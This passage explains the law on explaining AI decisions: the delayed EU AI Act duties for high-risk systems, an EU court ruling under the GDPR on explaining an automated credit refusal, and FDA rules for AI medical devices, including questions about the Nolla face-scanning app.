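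Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 delayed the main duties for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 86 is in a separate chapter that was originally due to apply from August 2026, but it will probably be of little use until the rules for the systems it covers take effect.

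An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a ten-euro-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A computation trace would fail this legal test, even if it meets Hempel's requirements. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

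In the United States, the FDA relies mainly on evidence of performance. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the agency asks makers of AI devices to describe the model and its data, test it on independent data, report results for different groups of patients and tell users about its limits, but not to explain how the weights produce a particular output. Bracic and colleagues note that the agency has authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, and that one of them can diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor.

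American law also lets an explanation replace some of this testing. Since 2016, software that advises doctors has been exempt from FDA review if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly, so Nolla's face-scanning app doesn't seem to qualify. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs FDA review and, if so, whether the company had the agency's permission before the pilot.
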